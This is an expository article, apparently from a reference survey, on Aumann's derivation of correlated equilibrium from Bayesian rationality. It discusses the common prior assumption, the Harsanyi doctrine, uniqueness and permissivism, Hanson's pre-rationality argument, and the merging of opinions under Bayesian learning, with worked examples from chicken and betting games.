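Aumann's theorem derives correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Each player has a prior and an information partition over a finite set of states, and each state specifies every player's action. Each player knows her own action, so it is the same at every state in a given cell of her partition. She is *Bayes rational* at a state if her action there maximises her expected payoff given her cell. If the players have a common prior and every player is Bayes rational at every state, then the distribution of their actions is a correlated equilibrium.

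The four boxes from the first section can replace the mediator's cards. As before, each is equally likely to hold the ball, Ann learns only whether it is in the first two or the last two, and Bob looks only in box 4. The ball has nothing to do with chicken, but suppose that they play like this:

| Box | Ann | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | drives on | swerves |
| 2 | drives on | swerves |
| 3 | swerves | swerves |
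| 4 | swerves | drives on |

If the ball is in box 1 or 2, Ann knows that Bob will swerve, so she drives on. If it is in box 3 or 4, she thinks Bob is equally likely to swerve or drive on, so she swerves, which gives her an expected payoff of 4 rather than 3.5. If Bob finds box 4 empty, he thinks Ann will swerve with probability 1/3. His expected payoff is then 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 2 = 10/3 from swerving and 7/3 from driving on, so he swerves. If he finds the ball, he knows that she will swerve, so he drives on. Both are Bayes rational at every state. The probabilities of their actions are a = 1/4, b = 1/4, c = 1/2 and d = 0, which satisfy the four conditions. Ann's expected payoff is 5.5 and Bob's is 4.25.

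The general proof uses the same averaging as the agreement theorem. Take any action j that Ann sometimes chooses, and any alternative q.

1. Ann chooses j throughout certain of her cells, P₁, P₂, …, Pₘ. Since she is rational in each of them, her expected gain from choosing j rather than q, given that cell, is at least 0.
2. Multiply each of these expected gains by her prior probability for the cell, and add them up. The cells together contain every state at which she chooses j, so the total is Σₖ p₁(j, k) × [u(j, k) − u(q, k)], where p₁(j, k) is her prior probability that she chooses j and Bob chooses k. This total is also at least 0.
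3. The same steps for Bob give his inequalities, with his prior p₂ in place of hers.
4. With a common prior, p₁ = p₂ = p. One distribution therefore satisfies everybody's inequalities, so it is a correlated equilibrium.

Only the fourth step uses the common prior. In *Proof of Proposition 3.11*, Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2007) make the argument without it and add it only to conclude that the equilibrium is "objective", meaning that all players assign the same probabilities. Without a common prior, each player's inequalities hold for his own prior, and the result is a subjective correlated equilibrium, a much weaker condition.

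The second step also explains why it doesn't matter if a player knows more than which action to take. Ann may choose j in several cells, with different expectations about what Bob will do in each. If j is at least as good as q in each of these cells, it is at least as good on average, so she would still be willing to choose j if she forgot everything except that she was to play j.

The distribution in the theorem consists of the players' prior probabilities for their actions, which need not match how often they take those actions. If whoever hides the ball always uses box 1, Ann will drive on and Bob will swerve every time, though their common prior gives this pair of actions a probability of only 1/2.

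### The converse

Aumann also proved that every correlated equilibrium can arise in this way. Given a correlated equilibrium, we take the action profiles with positive probability as the states and the equilibrium probabilities as the common prior, and let each player know only his own action. For the mediator's cards, this gives three equally likely states. Ann has one cell for the two in which she swerves and another for the one in which she drives on. Each player is then rational in every cell exactly when the inequalities that define a correlated equilibrium hold. Halpern and Moses (2016), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, combine the two directions by stating that a distribution is a correlated equilibrium if and only if some model with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality generates it. The Nash equilibria are the correlated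 equilibria in which the players' actions are independent.

Aumann kept his model finite and warned that an infinite one might bring unexpected difficulties. Zoble (2026), in *Universally Measurable Sets and Correlated Equilibria*, found such a difficulty in games with infinitely many strategies. In a finite game, correlated equilibrium can be defined by either of two equivalent conditions. The first is that no player can gain on average by following a rule for departing from their part. The second is that every part with positive probability is a best response for the player who hears it. Zoble proves that the conditions remain equivalent in infinite games whose payoff functions are Borel, a class that includes almost any function an economist would use. For some payoff functions outside this class, whether the conditions are equivalent depends on which axioms of set theory we accept. Zoble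 prefers the second condition as the definition because only it always corresponds to a common prior over states in which the players are rational and commonly believe that they are.

### Randomness as ignorance

Each player in Aumann's model chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the other players' uncertainty about it. Aumann considered this an advantage, since it is hard to believe that serious people make important decisions by coin toss. It also made mixed Nash equilibria look rather special to him. In the mixed equilibrium of chicken, Ann believes Bob will swerve with probability 2/3 whatever she does, and Bob knows this. With the mediator's cards, her probability that Bob swerves is 1/2 if she has heard "swerve" and 1 if she has heard "drive on". If Bob has heard "swerve", he doesn't know which probability she holds. Aumann thought that people are often uncertain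 in this way about what others expect of them, and that mixed strategies cannot represent this uncertainty.

In games with three or more players, one player may also expect the others to act alike without knowing what they will do. In one of Aumann's examples, Ann and Bob each choose between two actions, A and B, and a third player, Carol, chooses one of three bets. With her middle bet, all three players get 2 if Ann and Bob match, and nothing if they don't. One of her other bets pays her 3 if both choose A, and the other pays her 3 if both choose B. Suppose Ann and Bob have not colluded and may never have met, but Carol is sure they will match because they went to the same business school. She has no idea what the school teaches, so the middle bet pays her 2 and each of the others pays 1.5 on average. She therefore chooses the middle bet and everybody gets 2, whereas no mixed Nash equilibrium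 gives any player more than 1.

### Choices as part of the state

Hédoin (2016) points out in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that the states in Savage's theory do not include the decision-maker's own choice. Aumann's model includes that choice in the states because it describes the game from the standpoint of an outside observer.

The players also have to take this outside view. When the ball is in box 1, Ann knows that it is not in box 3, but Bob doesn't, and his choice depends on what he thinks she would do if it were there. To predict his choice, Ann has to consider what she would do in a state she has already ruled out.

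Ann's posterior is conditional on her cell, which includes the fact that she drives on. This raises the further puzzle of how her choice can help her predict Bob's. Aumann replied that she conditions on the information that led to her choice, not on the choice itself. Ann learns that the ball is in box 1 or 2, infers that Bob will swerve, and therefore drives on. An observer who saw only their actions would notice a correlation, but neither action causes the other.

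Under Aumann's definition of Bayes rationality, Ann keeps her probabilities for Bob's actions the same when she compares her action with an alternative. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma the common prior gives probability 1/2 to both players' cooperating and 1/2 to both defecting. If Ann treated her own choice as evidence about Bob's, she would expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and would cooperate. But under Aumann's definition, if her information makes her certain that Bob will cooperate, she compares the 2 she gets by cooperating with the 6 she would get by defecting, so cooperating is not Bayes rational.

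Hédoin counts the independence of the players' choices as a separate assumption behind the theorem. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, rejects this assumption. He argues that players who know each other's strategies will coordinate their choices, so one player cannot consider changing his strategy while holding the others' fixed. He finds that without the assumption, rational players may cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and correlated equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality.

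This objection is fair if players can respond to each other. But if neither Ann nor Bob learns the other's choice in time to react, Bob will do the same thing whatever Ann does. Most game theorists have this kind of game in mind. Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998) objects that a player's prior beliefs about her own actions are hard to make sense of, which is a problem only if the prior stage really took place.

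### Common knowledge of rationality

In his introduction, Aumann assumes that the players' rationality is common knowledge, but his theorem assumes that they are rational at every state. He shows that these assumptions are equivalent. If everyone is rational at every state, then the event that everyone is rational contains all the states, so it is common knowledge. Conversely, if rationality is common knowledge at the true state, then everyone is rational at every state in the cell of the meet that contains the true state. We can then discard the other states and apply the theorem to that cell, with the common prior conditioned on it.

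It is not enough for correlated equilibrium that the players are in fact rational. Suppose Ann and Bob can each choose heads, choose tails or stay out of a bet. If either stays out, nobody pays anything. If both choose a side, Ann wins $10 from Bob when the sides match, Bob wins $10 from Ann when they differ, and each pays a $1 fee to the house. In a correlated equilibrium, neither can expect to lose, because a player could always stay out. But their payoffs add to −$2 whenever both bet, and to zero otherwise. So in every correlated equilibrium, the probability that both bet is zero.

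Suppose there are two states. In the first, with probability 0.6, Bob is a compulsive gambler who always picks heads. In the second, he is Bayes rational and picks tails. Bob knows which state is true, and Ann doesn't. She picks heads, expecting 0.6 × $9 − 0.4 × $11 = $1. In the second state, Bob wins $9. Both players are rational in that state and they have a common prior, yet they bet, because Ann does not know that Bob is rational.

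Hellman (2013) shows in *Weakly rational expectations* that the theorem's assumptions can be weakened. He replaces the common prior with a distribution that only has to be consistent with each player's beliefs about actions, averaged over what that player might know. The players need to be rational only where this distribution gives positive probability. Some of them may suspect others of being irrational, but the payoffs they can expect are the same as with a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. This result does not cover the compulsive gambler, because any distribution consistent with Ann's beliefs gives him a probability of 0.6.

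### Is equilibrium unavoidable?

Aumann claimed that equilibrium is "an unavoidable consequence" of the Bayesian view. In his introduction, he stated the result assuming only that each player has a subjective probability distribution over the states, and that it is common knowledge that each maximises expected utility given his information. He said this common knowledge alone ensures a correlated equilibrium. But he also acknowledged that the common prior does not follow from the Bayesian approach. A Bayesian can therefore avoid the conclusion by rejecting the common prior, as the fourth step of the proof shows.

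Brandenburger and Dekel (1987), in *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, showed that without a common prior, common knowledge of rationality implies only that each player's action is *rationalizable*. An action is rationalizable if it is a best reply to some belief about the others' actions, where that belief gives positive probability only to actions that are themselves best replies to beliefs of the same kind, and so on. Betting in the last example is rationalizable. Ann may pick heads because she expects Bob to pick heads. She may expect this because she thinks that he expects her to pick tails. She would pick tails if she expected tails from him, and he would pick tails if he expected heads from her. Each step gives one of them a reason to bet, and the cycle can repeat forever. Ann and Bob may therefore both bet, each confident of winning $9, even though their rationality is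 common knowledge.

In one sense, Brandenburger and Dekel's result supports Aumann. They prove that the rationalizable actions are exactly those that players can take in an *a posteriori equilibrium*, a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player's action must be optimal even given information to which his own prior assigned probability zero. So rationality alone does lead to a kind of equilibrium, as Aumann claimed, but not to the correlated equilibrium named in his title. The weaker kind allows both players to expect to win the same bet, and Aumann himself thought that subjective equilibrium distorted the conflict of interest between players.

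Common knowledge of rationality isn't a consequence of the Bayesian approach either. Ann can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still suspect that Bob does not. The philosopher Isaac Levi says in *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) that players should use all the evidence they have about how others have behaved and are likely to behave. If Ann has watched Bob gamble compulsively for years, she may have reason to doubt his rationality. Aumann could reply that he was describing a world in which everybody takes the Bayesian view and everybody knows it, but that would still be an assumption about the players.

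Other authors have tried to reach correlated equilibrium without starting from priors. Brandl regards a correlated equilibrium as a set of recommendations and asks which rules for choosing recommendations are coherent. He requires that the rule never recommend an action that is worse than some other action whatever the other players do, and that a set of recommendations acceptable in each of two games also be acceptable when the players do not know which of the two they are playing. With a few further requirements, such as that adding a duplicate of an existing action makes no real difference, the only possible rule accepts every correlated equilibrium and nothing else. But Brandl's recommendations come from one probability distribution, which every player uses to work out what the others have been told. That is reasonable if the players can inspect the mediator's cards. If there is no mediator,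 it amounts to assuming a common prior.

Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games*, do derive a common prior. They start from the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea that a rational person should not accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. A player who chooses one action over another in effect accepts a gamble that pays the difference between their payoffs. Nau and McCardle imagine an observer who can take the other side of these gambles with all the players at once. They call an outcome *jointly coherent* if the observer cannot make a riskless profit from it, and prove that the jointly coherent outcomes are exactly those with positive probability in some correlated equilibrium. If players avoid all other outcomes, they act as if they had a common prior.

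In the betting example, the observer would take the other side of both players' bets. She would collect $2 if both bet and would never lose money, so it is not jointly coherent for both to bet. But de Finetti's argument is persuasive because the person who accepts the bad bets is sure to lose. Here only the pair is sure to lose, and one of the two will win $9. Ann could admit that she and Bob are together giving money to the observer and still expect all of it, and more, to come from Bob. To persuade her not to bet, we would have to give her a reason to doubt her own probabilities when she learns that Bob's are different.

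## Must people with the same information hold the same probabilities?

The Harsanyi doctrine holds that rational people's probabilities differ only when their information does. If Ann and Bob have the same information but different probabilities, the doctrine implies that at least one of them has made a mistake, which would give Ann a reason to doubt her own probabilities.

The common prior entered game theory as the solution to a technical problem. Suppose two firms compete on price and don't know each other's costs. The first firm's best price depends on its beliefs about the second firm's costs, its beliefs about the second firm's beliefs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, avoided this infinite regress. He imagined a lottery that draws each firm from a population of possible firms with different costs, finances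 and knowledge of their rivals. Both firms know the odds of the lottery, but each sees only its own draw. Each firm's beliefs about the other are then the lottery's odds, conditional on its own draw.

Harsanyi regarded the lottery as a simplified picture of the social process that had produced the two firms, seen by an outside observer who has exactly the information the firms have in common. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* (1968), he recommended, "in the absence of special reasons to the contrary", models in which people's beliefs fit this picture, and he extended his theory to cases in which they don't.

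This is advice to people who build models. It doesn't explain why two rational firms, if each stood where the observer stands, would give the lottery the same odds. Aumann offered an explanation in his 1987 paper, which we can set out as follows:

1. Tastes are personal. Nobody's tastes are biased or unbiased, and it makes no sense to ask an expert what one's tastes should be.
2. Probabilities can be biased, for instance by wishful thinking, and it does make sense to ask an expert for them.
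3. Probabilities should therefore be based on information, and not on anything personal.
4. So people who have always been fed precisely the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.
5. A player's prior consists of the probabilities she would have without any private information. Without private information, all players would have the same information. So rational players have the same prior.

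The last step is not in Aumann's text, but without it the argument would apply only to people who actually have the same information, and players in a game seldom do.

### Tastes and probabilities

Savage derived both a person's utilities, which measure how much she wants each possible result, and her probabilities from her preferences. Economists accepted that utilities differ from person to person but kept writing models in which probabilities do not. Aumann contrasted probabilities with tastes to explain this habit.

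Morris began his 1995 paper with Aumann's own question of why economists had treated beliefs and tastes differently, and he did not think rationality was the answer. Savage's axioms do not pick out one prior, so a defender of common priors must add an assumption and explain why it should restrict beliefs but not tastes. Hédoin calls the usual division between the two arbitrary. If a man pays far too much for flood insurance, we can explain this by an unusual fear of loss or by an unusual opinion about floods, and Hédoin does not think the first explanation is any less ad hoc.

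Choices alone do not always separate a person's probabilities from her utilities. Suppose Ann gives rain a probability of 2/3 and is deciding whether to hold a picnic. If we changed her probability to 1/2, but multiplied her utilities for results in the rain by 4/3 and her utilities for results in dry weather by 2/3, she would make the same choices, because every product of probability and utility would stay the same. Savage obtained a unique probability by assuming that the value of a prize to a person does not depend on which state occurs. Rescaling would let us assign everybody the same prior, but it would also let us assign them different ones, so it supports neither side. The economist Robin Hanson discusses this kind of rescaling in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He thinks we aren't free to rescale, because calling rain unlikely is different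 from saying that we care little about what happens when it rains.

Aumann also thought that probability and utility were distinct concepts, although choices reveal them together. He pointed to Savage's axiom that a person's choice of which event to bet on doesn't depend on the size of the prize. In Savage's example, a man picks one of two eggs and wins a prize if it is good. If he picks the brown egg when the prize is a dollar, he must also pick it when the prize is a thousand dollars. This requirement makes sense only if the man has an opinion about the eggs apart from what he wants.

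Aumann seems to be right that opinions differ from tastes. If Ann thinks an egg is good and it turns out to be rotten, that counts against her opinion, but nothing about the egg could count in the same way against her liking for eggs. This difference doesn't show that people with the same information must hold the same probabilities. The rule against wishful thinking excludes differences that come from what people want to be true, but two people with nothing at stake may still differ.

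The practice of consulting experts gives some support to the view that people with the same information should hold the same probabilities. A patient who asks a doctor how likely it is that a lump is malignant hopes to learn what she would think if she had the doctor's knowledge. If that knowledge supported 10% and 60% equally well, the doctor's answer of 10% would tell her little. But the answer would still be useful if the knowledge supported anything from 10% to 15%, and patients who ask for a second opinion don't assume that two doctors looking at the same scan must give the same number. The practice suggests that good information narrows the range of reasonable probabilities, perhaps very much, but it doesn't show that the range always shrinks to a single number.

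The fifth step of the argument also doesn't quite follow from the fourth. If the information Ann and Bob share supports several probabilities equally well, they have no rational basis for either differing or agreeing. Two strangers who each pick a seat in an empty cinema have no reason to choose different seats, but it would still be a coincidence if they chose the same one. To conclude that Ann and Bob must have the same prior, we have to assume that their shared information singles one out.

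### Would equally informed people bet?

Aumann suggested adding the common prior to Savage's theory through an axiom that risk-averse people with exactly the same information never bet against each other when rationality is common knowledge. The axiom needs an exception for hedging. A farmer who fears drought and a hotel owner who fears a wet summer can sensibly bet against each other on the rainfall, even if they agree on how likely a dry or a wet summer is.

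People who would never bet against each other, whatever information they shared, must have the same prior. Suppose Ann gives an event a probability of 1/2 and Bob gives it 2/3. Bob offers to pay Ann $7 if the event doesn't happen, provided that she pays him $5 if it does. Ann expects to gain 1/2 × $7 − 1/2 × $5 = $1, and Bob expects to gain 2/3 × $5 − 1/3 × $7 = $1. If they dislike risk, they may refuse a bet of this size, but the risk ordinarily becomes negligible beside the expected gain as the stakes shrink, so both will accept a small enough bet. The same is true of any two probabilities that differ.

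Aumann thought it "just possible" that Savage, who died in 1971, would have welcomed the CPA. Savage wrote that he had included every criterion of reasonable judgment known to him and would welcome any that he had overlooked. He also described the rival "necessary" view, on which evidence alone fixes every probability, as an extreme version of his own, with enough criteria added to leave no room for individual judgment. But he doubted that reasonable people with the same tastes and information would act alike, so he would presumably have wanted a reason for the new axiom.

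It is hard to find an argument for this axiom of the kind that supports his other axioms. A person who breaks one of those can come to see a fault by her own standards. If Ann prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, she will pay a little for each exchange and end up with the drink she started with. Betting with Bob because they disagree does not expose a fault like this, since one of them will win. The HET Website, a reference work on the history of economic thought, explains the subjective theory of probability with the example of a horse race, where most spectators know about equally little about the horses and the track but still back different horses. Hédoin also gives sports betting as an example of people who have the same information and disagree. Some people bet for fun, and some think they know more than they do, so racegoers do not refute an axiom about ideally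 rational people. But it does not seem obvious that some of them must be irrational.

The best reason for the axiom is that no single probability makes the bet favorable to both Ann and Bob, so their expectations cannot both be correct. Each must therefore think that the other is making a bad bet, even though the other is rational and has overlooked nothing. That is uncomfortable to believe, but whether it is also unreasonable depends on whether rational people can respond differently to the same information.

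### One rational response or several?

Philosophers have debated this question without reference to games. *Uniqueness* is the view that any body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities, so anyone who has that evidence but holds different probabilities is to some degree irrational. *Permissivism* is the view that some bodies of evidence allow more than one rational set of probabilities. The Harsanyi doctrine follows from uniqueness. The doctrine would be false if two people could rationally respond to the same evidence in different ways, even if each person's own standards made only one response rational for her.

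Roger White gave a well-known argument for uniqueness in 2005. If the evidence at a trial allowed a juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent, she wouldn't need to weigh it. She could take a pill that gave her one of the two beliefs at random, and either would be rational. But nobody would trust a verdict reached like that. Permissivists usually answer that a juror doesn't choose between the beliefs at random. She has her own way of weighing testimony against physical evidence, and she thinks it leads to the truth more often than other ways do. Another juror has a different way and thinks the same about his. This is a good answer as long as neither juror asks how they came to weigh evidence as they do, a question that becomes important in Hanson's argument.

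Permissivists have their own argument, based on an idea that goes back to William James, that we form beliefs with two aims, believing what is true and avoiding error. Believing everything would best serve the first aim and believing nothing the second, so everyone has to strike a balance.

An example shows how this could affect a prior. Suppose we score a probability x by the square of its distance from the truth, which is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Neither Ann nor Bob has any evidence. Ann is cautious and wants her worst possible score to be as low as possible, so she chooses 1/2, which scores 0.25 either way. Bob is bolder. He gives a weight of 0.7 to the better of his two possible scores and 0.3 to the worse. A probability of 1/2 has a weighted score of 0.25, but 0.7 has a weighted score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no probability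 does better. A probability of 0.3 does equally well, so another person as bold as Bob might choose that.

These people all have the same information, and none is guilty of wishful thinking, since none cares whether the event happens. They differ in how much they mind being badly wrong. If that is a matter of taste, as attitudes to risk usually are in economics, then tastes can affect probabilities in a way that Aumann's contrast does not exclude. A defender of uniqueness has to reply that only one attitude to error is rational. Caution is the natural candidate, especially where there is no evidence.

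### The principle of indifference

Ann's cautious choice agrees with the principle of indifference, an old rule that we should give possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. Such a rule could in theory supply the one prior that everybody ought to have. Hédoin reports that Harsanyi came to believe that Bayesians can accept a single correct set of probabilities for a given situation, and listed simplicity and the principle of indifference among the criteria for finding it.

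The principle gives an answer only after somebody has described the possibilities. Suppose Ann and Bob know only that a car took between one and two minutes to travel a mile. Ann considers every time in this range equally likely, so her probability that the car took less than a minute and a half is 1/2. Bob works out that the car's average speed was between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and he considers every speed in that range equally likely. The car took less than a minute and a half if it averaged more than 40 miles an hour, which is true of two thirds of Bob's range, so his probability is 2/3. Ann and Bob have the same information, since either could work out the other's range, and each has applied the principle correctly. They could now make the bet for $7 and $5.

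The principle works well for a ball in one of four boxes, because nobody would describe the possibilities differently. For the car, we could argue for Ann's description because the clock measures time, or for Bob's because drivers decide how fast to go. But both arguments depend on opinions about cars and drivers, and Ann and Bob were supposed to do without such opinions.

Uniqueness may still be true even if we have no formula for the correct prior. A reader of Overcoming Bias asked how people were supposed to construct the common prior, and suggested that without a method they would do better to accept their differences and get on with life. On the same blog, Hanson compares uniqueness to the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1, which we can accept without knowing the probability of any particular event. The comparison is fair in principle, but uniqueness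 is less useful. If Ann's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 1.2, she knows that she should reduce them. If she and Bob give an event probabilities of 1/2 and 2/3, uniqueness implies that at least one of them is wrong, but neither can tell who it is or which way to move.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, take a third position. They think that the choice of a prior is arbitrary without information, and that admitting we don't know enough to have one can be more rational than pretending we do. Ann and Bob would then both decline to give the car's time a probability. They wouldn't disagree, but they wouldn't have a common prior either, because neither would have a prior.

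Hédoin describes a further difficulty in games. Suppose some list of criteria did fix the rational probabilities for natural events. In a game, Ann also needs a probability for what Bob will do, which depends on what he believes. Suppose Ann and Bob are strangers about to meet on a narrow path, and according to the criteria they should expect strangers to keep left. If both accept the criteria and know this about each other, both will keep left, as they expected. But if Ann doubts that Bob accepts the criteria, she should not use them to predict what he will do. Hédoin concludes that no criteria can fix the rational probabilities for social events unless everyone already shares those criteria.

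A defender of uniqueness could reply that Ann has some evidence about what Bob accepts, and that there is only one rational response to that evidence too. This is consistent, but her evidence would then have to fix her probabilities for Bob's criteria, for his opinion about her criteria, and so on through her whole belief hierarchy. Reason alone would then have to settle the regress that Harsanyi's lottery was meant to avoid.

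### What counts as information?

Aumann's argument concerns people who have always been fed precisely the same information, and there may be no such people. He described the CPA, roughly, as the view that differences in probability should be explained by differences in "information and experience". Experience includes a person's upbringing and, with a little stretching, could even include her genes, as a record of what helped her ancestors survive. On this broad reading, even identical twins have different information, and the racegoers are not a counterexample to the Harsanyi doctrine.

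Part of this is reasonable. A doctor with thirty years of practice may feel sure that a patient is seriously ill without being able to tell a colleague why. Her unease comes from thousands of earlier patients, and it is still information.

In Aumann's model, information affects a player's probabilities only when the player conditions the common prior on it. Suppose Ann had cheerful parents and Bob had gloomy ones, and they disagree about whether a new restaurant will survive. To treat their upbringing as information, we include it in the description of each state. If the common prior makes a cheerful upbringing equally likely whether or not the restaurant survives, conditioning on hers doesn't change Ann's probability of survival, and upbringing can't explain the disagreement.

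So upbringing and the restaurant's survival must be connected. Perhaps cheerful families are more common in prosperous towns, where restaurants do well. Suppose the restaurant survives with probability 1/2, every upbringing is either cheerful or gloomy, and anyone in the town has a cheerful one with probability 2/3 if the restaurant will survive and 1/3 if it won't. Then Ann, whose upbringing was cheerful, gives survival a probability of 2/3, and Bob, whose upbringing was gloomy, gives it 1/3. Their upbringings now explain the difference. But if they are old friends who know all about each other's childhoods, each has both pieces of evidence. If the two upbringings are independent given the restaurant's fate, the evidence cancels out, and both friends should say 1/2.

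If differences in upbringing matter only as information, as the broad reading holds, people who know each other's histories should stop disagreeing because of those differences. But old friends and married couples often know each other's histories very well, and one still remains optimistic and the other pessimistic about the same restaurants.

A defender can always say that the friends have not managed to convey some experience, and in any given case this may be true. But if every difference in probability counts as proof of a hidden difference in information, no two people could ever violate the doctrine, and we learn nothing about anyone by accepting it. It would also be of no use to economists. Aumann valued the CPA because it let them isolate the effects of information. In a typical auction model, the only difference between bidders that affects their probabilities is what they have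 learned about the painting. If everything the bidders have ever experienced counts as information, the economist has to include all of it in the model or explain why it can be left out.

### Where priors come from

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, defends common priors without a theory of which probabilities a given body of information supports. He starts from people's beliefs about what caused their own opinions. If you were convinced that fleas sing, and then learned that you believed this because an experimenter had altered your brain, you would probably think it irrational to keep believing it. Hanson suggests that it may be just as irrational to be more optimistic than your sister only because you inherited different genes.

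The standard model leaves no room for doubt about priors, so Hanson reasons about their origins in his larger model. For two players, the argument goes like this:

1. A *pre-state* is an ordinary state combined with an assignment of priors to the players. For example, the universe is infinite, Ann has prior P, and Bob has prior R.
2. Each player has a *pre-prior*, a probability distribution over the pre-states. Ann's pre-prior, q, represents what she would reasonably have thought before she knew which priors she and Bob would get. Bob's may be different.
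3. Ann is *pre-rational* if her prior is what she would get by conditioning her pre-prior on the assignment of priors. So for any ordinary event E, q(E | Ann has P and Bob has R) = P(E).
4. If they had received each other's priors, the same condition would give q(E | Ann has R and Bob has P) = R(E).
5. Suppose Ann thinks that a swap was possible and that it would have had no bearing on E. Then the left sides of the two equations are equal, so P(E) = R(E).

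The result is surprising because it requires only that Ann's own beliefs be consistent with each other. It therefore avoids the objection to Aumann's no-bet axiom, that people who break it do nothing wrong by their own standards.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose that, given the data, the first astronomer's prior makes an infinite universe 70% likely and the second's makes it 40% likely. The first astronomer believes that a genetic lottery decided who got which prior, and that the opposite result was equally likely. If she is pre-rational, her pre-prior gives an infinite universe a probability of 0.7 if she got the higher prior and 0.4 if she got the lower, or 0.55 overall. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she got the higher prior is (0.5 × 0.7)/0.55, or about 64%, if the universe is infinite, and (0.5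 × 0.3)/0.45, or about 33%, if it is finite, so a pre-rational astronomer has to believe that the result of the genetic lottery depended on whether the universe is infinite.

She can avoid this by adopting the same prior as her colleague. Otherwise she has to believe that her prior had "special origins", as Hanson puts it in his later post. This means believing that the process that gave it to her was sensitive to the truth, and that she can learn nothing more about the universe from her colleague's prior once she has taken account of her own. Her colleague has to believe the same about his prior. Hanson doesn't think biology supports either of them, since the laws of inheritance apply equally to everyone. He makes a similar point about opinions that children pick up from the adults around them. Some children may be better at extracting information from what they see, but that is a difference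 in information, which the model already allows for.

The obvious objection is that nobody could have known about genes before having any beliefs. Hanson answers this by conditioning both sides of the equation on the background knowledge people now have about how priors arise. The rest of the argument does not change.

A critic can reject the third step and ask why Ann's prior should agree with a pre-prior that she never held. Hanson uses the pre-prior to represent Ann's beliefs about how her prior arose, and asks for the two to be as consistent as possible. But if Ann's prior has to agree with her pre-prior, then her opinions begin with the pre-prior, which must have come from somewhere too. We could ask her to justify it by a pre-pre-prior, and so on. If we may stop at the pre-prior, a subjectivist will ask why we may not stop at the prior.

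The example of the altered brain doesn't fully answer this. Someone who learns of the experiment can return to her earlier opinions about fleas, which she thinks were better founded. Someone born optimistic has no earlier opinions, so if she discounts her optimism, it isn't clear what should replace it. But an astronomer who rejects pre-rationality has to say that a random process unconnected with the universe gave her her prior, that it could just as easily have given her the other one, and that she will keep betting on hers anyway. This position is consistent, but few scientists would want to defend it publicly.

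She might instead deny that the swap was possible and give it a probability of zero, in which case the fourth step doesn't apply. A permissivist juror who thinks her way of weighing evidence is better might say this, arguing that she adopted it for good reasons and would have done so whatever her genes. Hanson's argument puts her under pressure to explain what those reasons were and why they didn't persuade the other juror.

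The argument is weaker for games than for astronomy, because the states in a game include what the players do. In the game of chicken, whether Bob swerves depends on his beliefs, and so partly on his prior. But if Ann is pre-rational, then given her own prior, Bob's prior can't affect her probability for any event, including his swerving. If each of them draws a prior independently, as siblings draw their genes, Ann can't be pre-rational and also believe that Bob acts on his beliefs. She could do both only if her prior varied with his, so that she expected him to swerve more often exactly when he had a more timid prior. Hanson's reasoning therefore gives two astronomers a good reason to worry about their disagreement, but it doesn't give Ann and Bob a common prior over each other's choices, which Aumann needed for correlated equilibrium.

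## Could shared experience or culture give people a common prior?

The arguments for the Harsanyi doctrine tried to show that reason alone gives people with the same information the same probabilities. Economists who assume a common prior could rely on a weaker claim. People who have watched the same world for long enough may have reached nearly the same probabilities, whatever they started with. Or people who grew up in one culture may have learned to expect the same things of each other. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, describe learning as the typical justification for the common prior assumption (CPA).

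### Learning from the same data

Savage let reasonable people start with different probabilities, but he also proved that a person who gathers plenty of relevant evidence is almost certain to become convinced of the truth. In his proof, she considers several hypotheses and makes repeated observations, which are independent of each other given each hypothesis. Each observation multiplies her odds between two hypotheses by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. Over many observations, the product of these ratios almost certainly favors the true hypothesis strongly enough to outweigh her starting odds. Evidence cannot convince her of the truth if she gave the true hypothesis a probability of zero at the start, or if another hypothesis makes every observation exactly as likely as the true one does.

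If Ann and Bob both meet Savage's conditions and see the same observations, they become nearly certain of the same thing, so they nearly agree. Suppose they are estimating a coin's chance of heads. Ann's prior is Beta(1, 1), which makes every chance between 0 and 1 equally likely, and Bob's is Beta(8, 2), which favors high chances. Someone with a Beta(α, β) prior who sees s heads in t tosses estimates the chance of heads as (s + α)/(t + α + β). If 70% of the tosses are heads, their estimates are:

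| Tosses | Heads | Ann's estimate | Bob's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.667 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.696 | 0.709 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.700 | 0.701 |

The numbers α and β stay fixed while s and t grow, so the priors matter less and less.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities over endless sequences of observations, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. Then, with Q-probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event after n observations shrinks to zero as n grows. If the condition holds in both directions, the two people agree about which events have probability zero, and each is certain that their opinions will merge.

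The proof in QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* uses the ratio between the probabilities that the two people gave to everything they have seen so far. The ratio changes whenever an observation surprises one of them more than the other. Under the theorem's condition, it settles at some positive number, so new observations eventually surprise both people about equally, which means their predictions are nearly the same. If the coin keeps landing heads 70% of the time, Bob's probability for the whole record settles at about 1.8 times Ann's.

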